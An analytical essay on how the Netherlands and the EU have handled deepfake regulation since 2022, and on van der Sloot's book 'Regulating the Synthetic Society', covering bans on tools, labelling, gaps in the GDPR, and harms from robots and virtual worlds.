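In November 2022 the MP Van der Werf asked what the government thought of banning deepfake tools for the consumer market. In its answer, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Werf* (2022), the government agreed that enforcement was complex and deferred its position on the ban to the coming response to the report. Queeny Rajkowski, an MP for the VVD, proposed a motion asking for a bill that would at least ban making, offering, spreading, downloading or using deepfake technology, or any technology that people can use to generate deepfakes.

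Officials advised against a ban in January 2023. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief inzake WODC onderzoeken naar regulering van deepfakes* (2023), they wrote that the worst conduct was already illegal, that a wider ban would affect good uses and free expression, and that people who meant harm could easily get around it. Weerwind and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius gave parliament the same reasons in June and also objected to the 96% figure.

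The report had already addressed the first of these reasons. It acknowledged that most harmful deepfakes were illegal, but proposed looking at the tools because the authorities could not enforce the rules against them, so repeating that the conduct is illegal does not answer its argument.

They had also conceded that some people would evade a ban, just as some buy guns on the black market, but wrote that the law still keeps guns out of most people's hands. They wanted to stop casual use by millions, whereas the ministers mainly considered determined offenders. The comparison with guns is weak, however, because anyone can copy software for free and download it from abroad. A ban on supply might deter a schoolboy who searches an app store, but probably not someone who runs a website for such videos.

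The ministers listed history lessons, synthetic brain scans for medical research, art, funny videos at home and satire as lawful uses. The first two are professional uses, which the authors would have allowed. These two examples are a stronger objection to the motion, which, as the ministers described it, made no exception for professionals. Satire is also a strong objection. The authors admitted it would be lost but considered this a small sacrifice. In arguing for option 10, they did not examine whether it is compatible with freedom of expression.

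They had no answer to the ministers' objection to the 96% figure. The ministers said that it comes from a consultancy's count of videos, and that no research shows citizens in general to be responsible for them. The MrDeepFakes case partly supports both sides. Prosecutors suspect a private citizen working at home, which fits the authors' view of who makes such videos, but he is also suspected of being the driving force behind the Dutch part of the site. A ban on supply has to be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary, so taking the tools away from everyone is harder to justify if a few people make a large share of the material.

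The ministers rejected option 11 mainly because article 7 of the Dutch Constitution forbids the state from requiring people to get permission before they publish. The authors had not discussed this article when they set out the option. The article is a strong objection to requiring videos to be submitted to the Data Protection Authority in advance, at least if the authority could refuse a video. It applies less clearly to detection by platforms, since a platform that blocks a video is not the state, and the ministers wrote only that a compulsory authenticity check would be in tension with the article.

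They also accepted one kind of prior check. Sites that select their own material must make sure that the people shown have explicitly agreed to publication, or risk having to pay damages. An Amsterdam court had applied this rule in February 2022 to a hosting service that involved itself in the content. The site bears the risk but needs nobody's permission, so the check avoids the problem with article 7. It also makes the party that earns money from the video responsible for checking consent.

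The authors wanted the impact assessment because its absence would be easy to prove. The ministers partly missed this point when they wrote that an assessment would add little, because anyone can usually see without one that a deepfake breaches the GDPR. Their argument that an independent regulator, not the cabinet, decides what to investigate was stronger.

They accepted option 12. They planned to include information about sexual deepfakes in the publicity for the new law on sexual offences and to set up an accessible reporting point for clearly unlawful content, which they expected to start in early 2024.

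### Reporting, labelling and the European ban

By September 2025 the ministry was supporting Helpwanted, an Offlimits service where people can get help and report illegal content. The minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van der Werf, Six Dijkstra, Kathmann en Michon-Derkzen* (2025) add that ACM had made Offlimits a trusted flagger on 15 July, which means that platforms must give its reports priority under the EU's Digital Services Act. If the platform obeys the law, a victim needs fewer of the lawsuits described above. The minister admitted that operators of deepfake sites often hide their identity or are based outside the EU, where a trusted flagger has much less influence.

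In 2023 the ministers also hoped that labelling would help. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated material in machine-readable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies article 50 from 2 August 2026. But the disclosure duty applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity. It therefore doesn't cover most deepfakes between citizens, which were the subject of the report. The marking duty can still cover them because it applies to the providers of the software used to make them.

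Labels help against fraud and fake news, where the harm depends on people believing the fake. They do little about sexual deepfakes. Visitors to MrDeepFakes knew from the site's name that the videos were fake, but the women in them were still victims.

The government has since moved closer to the idea of a ban. In April 2026 Van Weel, the justice minister, wrote that he was exploring a ban on offering "nudifying" tools, which remove people's clothes in photographs. In his answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (2026), he said that little was known about how well it would work. He also acknowledged that existing European law mainly allows action afterwards, which was the authors' complaint in 2021.

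The EU acted first. In March, the member states and the European Parliament both supported amending the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate explicit deepfakes without consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

This is much narrower than option 10. It does not affect satire, film or the grandmother's voice, because it covers only systems that produce a kind of image nobody has a right to make. It also avoids much of the difficulty of defining deepfake technology, and suppliers will find a rule for the whole EU market harder to ignore than a Dutch one. It supports the authors' view that the law can regulate the tools themselves, and the ministers' view that a ban should target what makes the conduct wrong.

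The main doubt is still whether people will evade the ban. The Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban works mainly through suppliers. It gives regulators a reason to act against a company that sells a nudification app in Europe. It does much less about free software that someone already has on his computer, because the police still have to find him after he has made the video.

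## What does "Regulating the Synthetic Society" add to the report?

*Regulating the Synthetic Society* (van der Sloot, 2024) discusses four AI technologies that change what people take to be real: deepfakes, humanoid robots, augmented reality (which adds computer-made sights, sounds or smells to the user's surroundings) and virtual reality (which replaces those surroundings). Its subject is much larger than that of the EU's ban, which lawmakers agreed on two years later and which covers one kind of deepfake software.

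The first three of the book's six chapters explain the technologies and their uses. Chapter 4 is about their effects on society, chapter 5 goes through existing law, and chapter 6 discusses possible solutions. The 2021 report was about Dutch law, but the book is mainly about EU legislation and the European Convention on Human Rights. Van der Sloot mostly leaves out criminal law and tort law, because they differ from country to country. In the report, however, most of the existing law that covered harmful deepfakes was criminal law. The legal gaps look larger in the book partly because he leaves out much of the law that might fill them.

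Van der Sloot uses "synthetic society" to mean one in which AI produces so much of what people experience that they may no longer be able to establish what is real. He asks the reader to imagine 2034, when anyone can make a deepfake in under a minute and detection software recognises only about half of them. Somebody posts a video of white men desecrating a Quran. Left-wing media are outraged, a right-wing outlet interviews a critic of Islam and comedians joke about it, but nobody knows whether the desecration happened.

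### What the four technologies have in common

Van der Sloot chose these four technologies because they affect people's perception of reality in different ways. A humanoid robot imitates a person, a deepfake misrepresents one, augmented reality adds a layer to the world, and virtual reality replaces it. He admits that the boundaries are vague, since a single headset can combine several of these. But the four cause similar problems for the law, which tends to rely on yes-or-no categories for things that come in degrees.

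If one person owns a robot that collects medicine from a pharmacy, data about its errand reveal something about that person's health, so the GDPR applies. But if a whole neighbourhood shares the robot, the same data probably aren't about anyone in particular. There is no obvious number of owners at which the data stop being personal.

Deepfakes of dead people raise a similar problem, since the GDPR doesn't protect the dead. A deepfake of Cleopatra saying hello is nobody's personal data, but one of Queen Elizabeth II calling her son a nitwit would be personal data about King Charles. Most deepfakes of dead people fall between these examples.

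Augmented-reality glasses may record everyone the wearer meets. The wearer would have to tell each person what the glasses collect and why, which van der Sloot thinks would take at least a minute. If the wearer walks past two men kissing on a bench, the glasses probably also process data about their sexual orientation. The GDPR normally forbids processing such data without explicit consent, and kissing in public doesn't count as consent.

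In virtual reality, someone could make an avatar that closely resembles an acquaintance and have it do things she would never do. Data about the avatar would be personal data about her. But the GDPR's accuracy rule probably wouldn't help her, even if other users thought less of her, because a virtual world, like a film, doesn't claim to represent reality.

### How synthetic material does harm

A fake can do damage even if nobody believes it. Van der Sloot gives the example of a girl whose classmates know that a sex video of her is fake but still see her differently. She may come to see herself differently too. Some of Donald Trump's supporters might share an obviously fake video of Hillary Clinton insulting them because it fits what they already think of her. Corrections help only partly, because they usually reach fewer people than the original and are less memorable, and denying a rumour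 can make people suspect it is partly true.

People can also dismiss real events as fake. Van der Sloot cites polls in which about 70% of Republicans believed that Joe Biden had not legitimately won the 2020 election, and he thinks synthetic media could push such numbers higher. But the polls suggest that people don't need deepfakes to reject a true result. He is more convincing on how hard it will be to check a suspicious video. Experts advise people to look at the context, such as whether other sources confirm the video, but AI can also produce news sites, social media accounts and Wikipedia pages that seem to confirm it.

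In court, this gives every party a reason to call unwelcome evidence fake. The judge then has to listen to experts who disagree, or decide what to do with a software estimate that the evidence is 68% likely to be authentic. Cases take longer and cost more, and the judge may still accept a fake or exclude a genuine recording. Anyone convicted can keep claiming that the evidence was fabricated.

The press needs time to check whether images are real. When a footballer left the pitch for medical reasons during a European Championship match, a photograph on Twitter seemed to show that he was still alive. Many traditional media took quite a while to mention it, because it might have been fake. An outlet that checks such pictures has to pay for the work and publishes later than rivals that don't check. Eventually it may stop using material from the public, including genuine footage from witnesses.

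Foreign governments and domestic interest groups can use fakes to influence elections, and voters who don't know what to believe may stop following the news. Van der Sloot also worries that fewer people will want to stand for office. Online abuse already drives some politicians out, and others may be put off by knowing that their children's classmates will look up pornographic deepfakes of them.

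His account of women's safety is close to the one in the report. He again cites a count that found 96% of deepfake videos were non-consensual pornography, although the Dutch ministers had objected to it the year before. He adds that sex robots may encourage men to treat women as objects. Robots also bring physical dangers. For example, a hacker could stop a care robot from reminding an elderly man to take his medicine.

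Personal autonomy is the subject on which the chapter goes furthest beyond the report. A care robot can let an elderly woman live at home without depending on her children. But the company behind it learns a great deal about her and decides how many mistakes its diagnostic software may make. Her family might program the robot to give her one shower a day instead of three, to save money. If she stops taking her medicine because she no longer wants to live, somebody has to decide whether the robot should tell her doctor.

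Van der Sloot also fears that people will lose abilities they no longer use. He borrows a story from the philosopher Hegel in which two people fight and one becomes the other's master. The master lives off the servant's work and learns little, while the servant learns to grow crops, make things and live with others. People who leave their essays, housework and love lives to machines could end up like the master. The analogy is not evidence, and he also describes a more encouraging experiment, in which elderly people who lived alone had a fairly simple robot called Alice for a month. Most were sorry to see it go.

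Software can also take away the choice to disobey. People can break an ordinary law and argue about it in court, but a virtual world can make a forbidden act impossible. The company that runs it makes and enforces the rules, can change them overnight, and settles disputes. Van der Sloot doubts that Rosa Parks, the American civil rights activist, could have made her bus protest in such a world. His argument is much stronger for virtual worlds that people need for school or work than for games, which players can leave if they dislike the rules.

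### What he would change in the law

According to *Disruptive AI calls for a disruptive legal response* (2024), Tilburg University's press release for the book, van der Sloot answers the question of how to regulate generative AI. He himself promises less in chapter 1, where he writes that there are no easy solutions and that readers may end up with more questions than answers. Most of his proposals, like those from 2021, are options for legislators to consider.

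The household exemption is one of them. Van der Sloot explains that it originally had three justifications. An explicit drawing of a neighbour that stays at home does little harm, nobody could enforce a rule against it, and trying to would require Orwellian surveillance. He thinks the first no longer holds, because a deepfake is far more convincing than a drawing and can be put online with one click, so the exemption may need revision. This repeats option 5 with a fuller argument, but he concedes that the other two justifications still apply. They are close to the ministers' objection that a narrower exemption would require enforcement inside people's homes, and showing that private deepfakes are harmful doesn't answer that objection.

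The book adds cases that the report on citizens' deepfakes did not have to settle. For example, a care robot might share data about an elderly woman and her visitors with her three children and eight grandchildren. It is unclear whether that still counts as a household activity, especially if a company processes the data for profit.

Van der Sloot has become more cautious about what the GDPR's accuracy rule forbids. In 2021 he and his co-authors suggested that a strict reading would forbid every deepfake the GDPR covers. He still points out that the rule has no exception for trivial mistakes, so writing that Angela Merkel has brown eyes could in theory lead to a penalty. But he now thinks it unlikely that every small manipulation would be penalised, and says it is unclear how the rule should apply to realities made by AI.

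He takes option 3 further in discussing the dead. Under the European Convention, relatives can complain about the treatment of a dead person only if it affects them closely enough. Legislators could forbid certain uses of the dead, or set default rules that people could override for themselves. He asks, for example, whether a widow should be free to keep talking to a deepfake of her husband, and whether dead actors should appear in new films. Strict rules would also restrict uses he lists among the technology's benefits, such as grief therapy and museum tours given by deepfakes of dead artists.

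"Regulating the Synthetic Society" also returns to options 7 and 8, on falsehoods and elections. Human rights law generally allows action against a false statement only if it harms someone's interests or the general interest. Such harm is hard to prove for fake satellite images of Russian missiles near Latvia, or a video that makes a politician's rally look crowded. Legislators could ban clearly untrue statements, but then somebody would have to decide what is true. Van der Sloot replies that judges already do this in defamation cases and that many European countries have rules on Holocaust denial. But defamation law protects a particular person and Holocaust denial rules concern a particular crime, so a general ban would reach much further.

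For elections, van der Sloot suggests letting candidates claim damages, letting courts order removal without first hearing the other side, and making deliberate deception a crime. He admits that political debate is often about what is true, and that such laws do little against foreign states.

He also returns to option 6, on public figures. Stronger protection might keep good people in politics, but it could restrict satire and criticism. Existing law gives public figures some protection. In one case, a newspaper mocked an investigative journalist over a leaked sex video without publishing the video. The European Court of Human Rights found no legitimate public interest in exploiting the breach of her privacy to ridicule her. Van der Sloot infers that people who share or comment on an unlawful deepfake may have legal obligations even if they didn't make it.

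"Regulating the Synthetic Society" adds several ideas that have no counterpart in the report's twelve options. The GDPR restricts automated decisions only when no human is involved, so van der Sloot suggests updating that rule. Discrimination is also harder to prove when a system weighs 5,000 factors than when an official weighs five. The European Court of Human Rights recognises a right to mental integrity, mostly in cases that also involved the body. Van der Sloot is unsure whether that right would protect someone whose glasses steer them into a shop without their noticing.

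His discussion of rights for robots and avatars is more speculative. If the ban on slavery applied to robots, factories probably couldn't keep using them as they do now, and if robots could vote, they might eventually outnumber human voters. He concludes that existing human rights don't suit robots and avatars and that any rights for them would need a separate list, which he doesn't expect in the coming years.

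### Licences, prior checks and the 90% forecast

In 2021 van der Sloot and his co-authors called a ban on deepfake tools for citizens a serious option. In chapter 4 of the book, van der Sloot extends the idea to humanoid robots but puts it more tentatively. He writes that society could contemplate allowing only licensed professional parties, such as film companies, hospitals and the police, to use either technology. The elderly woman in his example could then presumably have a care robot only through a licensed provider.

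He also has a new argument for restricting the technology. The report's argument was based on how people used deepfake tools, and it did not call the tools bad in themselves. Now he argues that misrepresenting reality is part of what deepfake technology is, much as peeling is what a potato peeler is for. This doesn't fit all his own examples. An ALS patient who can no longer speak and uses a synthetic copy of their own voice misrepresents very little.

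*Regulating the Synthetic Society* also still considers prior checks. A section of chapter 5 compares regulation before and after the event, with options ranging from regulating a technology's production to judging its use afterwards. According to Palašta's (2024) review in a Czech law journal, *Sloot, B. van der*, van der Sloot argues in the last chapter for stronger supervision and preventive measures because a few large companies often control these technologies. Checks on those companies would avoid one weakness of option 11, one form of which relied on citizens to submit their own unlawful videos.

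Palašta, a doctoral student at Masaryk University, praises the book for bringing together legal questions that few academics would connect, and for looking beyond language models. He doesn't regard its conclusions as final, because the technology is changing and the EU is gradually filling some of the gaps. He also thinks synthetic technologies may spread more slowly in Europe than van der Sloot assumes, since rules on data, copyright, cybersecurity and liability delay new products. This objection is good when applied to robots, which companies have to sell and maintain, but weaker for deepfake software, which people can download from abroad.

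The speed matters because van der Sloot concedes that people have feared new media since Plato doubted writing, and that those fears came only partly true. He thinks AI is different because its fakes are more convincing and there will be far more of them. He supports his claim about volume with the report's forecast, but gives it a later date. The book's blurb mentions experts who expect more than 90% of digital content to be wholly or partly AI-generated in five years, so by about 2029. Chapter 4 gives a period of about four years and includes content that people have merely manipulated digitally.

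Palašta's review is an example of how little AI use "partly" may imply. He discloses in a footnote that he used ChatGPT to correct his grammar and style and make the text easier to follow. The review is probably partly AI-generated by the blurb's definition, but it isn't fake.

Much of the book doesn't depend on the forecast. One sexual deepfake can harm a girl, and one robot can make an elderly woman dependent on a company, however much online content is synthetic. The problems with the GDPR would also exist if only 10% of content were synthetic. The forecast matters more to the claim that courts may have to check every piece of digital evidence, and to the case for keeping the technology from citizens.

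In chapter 1, van der Sloot cautions that most revolutionary predictions about technology have failed and that many of his sources are companies with something to sell. He writes that the book explores what would happen if the technologies succeeded. The book's publicity is less cautious. According to the blurb, the effects on democracy and the courts "might be unprecedented"; according to the library abstract, they "will be".

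Van der Sloot wants to act early because in ten years it may be too late to introduce rules. That is a good reason to prepare laws even if the forecast is uncertain, but a weaker reason to restrict the tools now, because citizens would lose the useful applications whether or not the predicted flood of fakes arrived.
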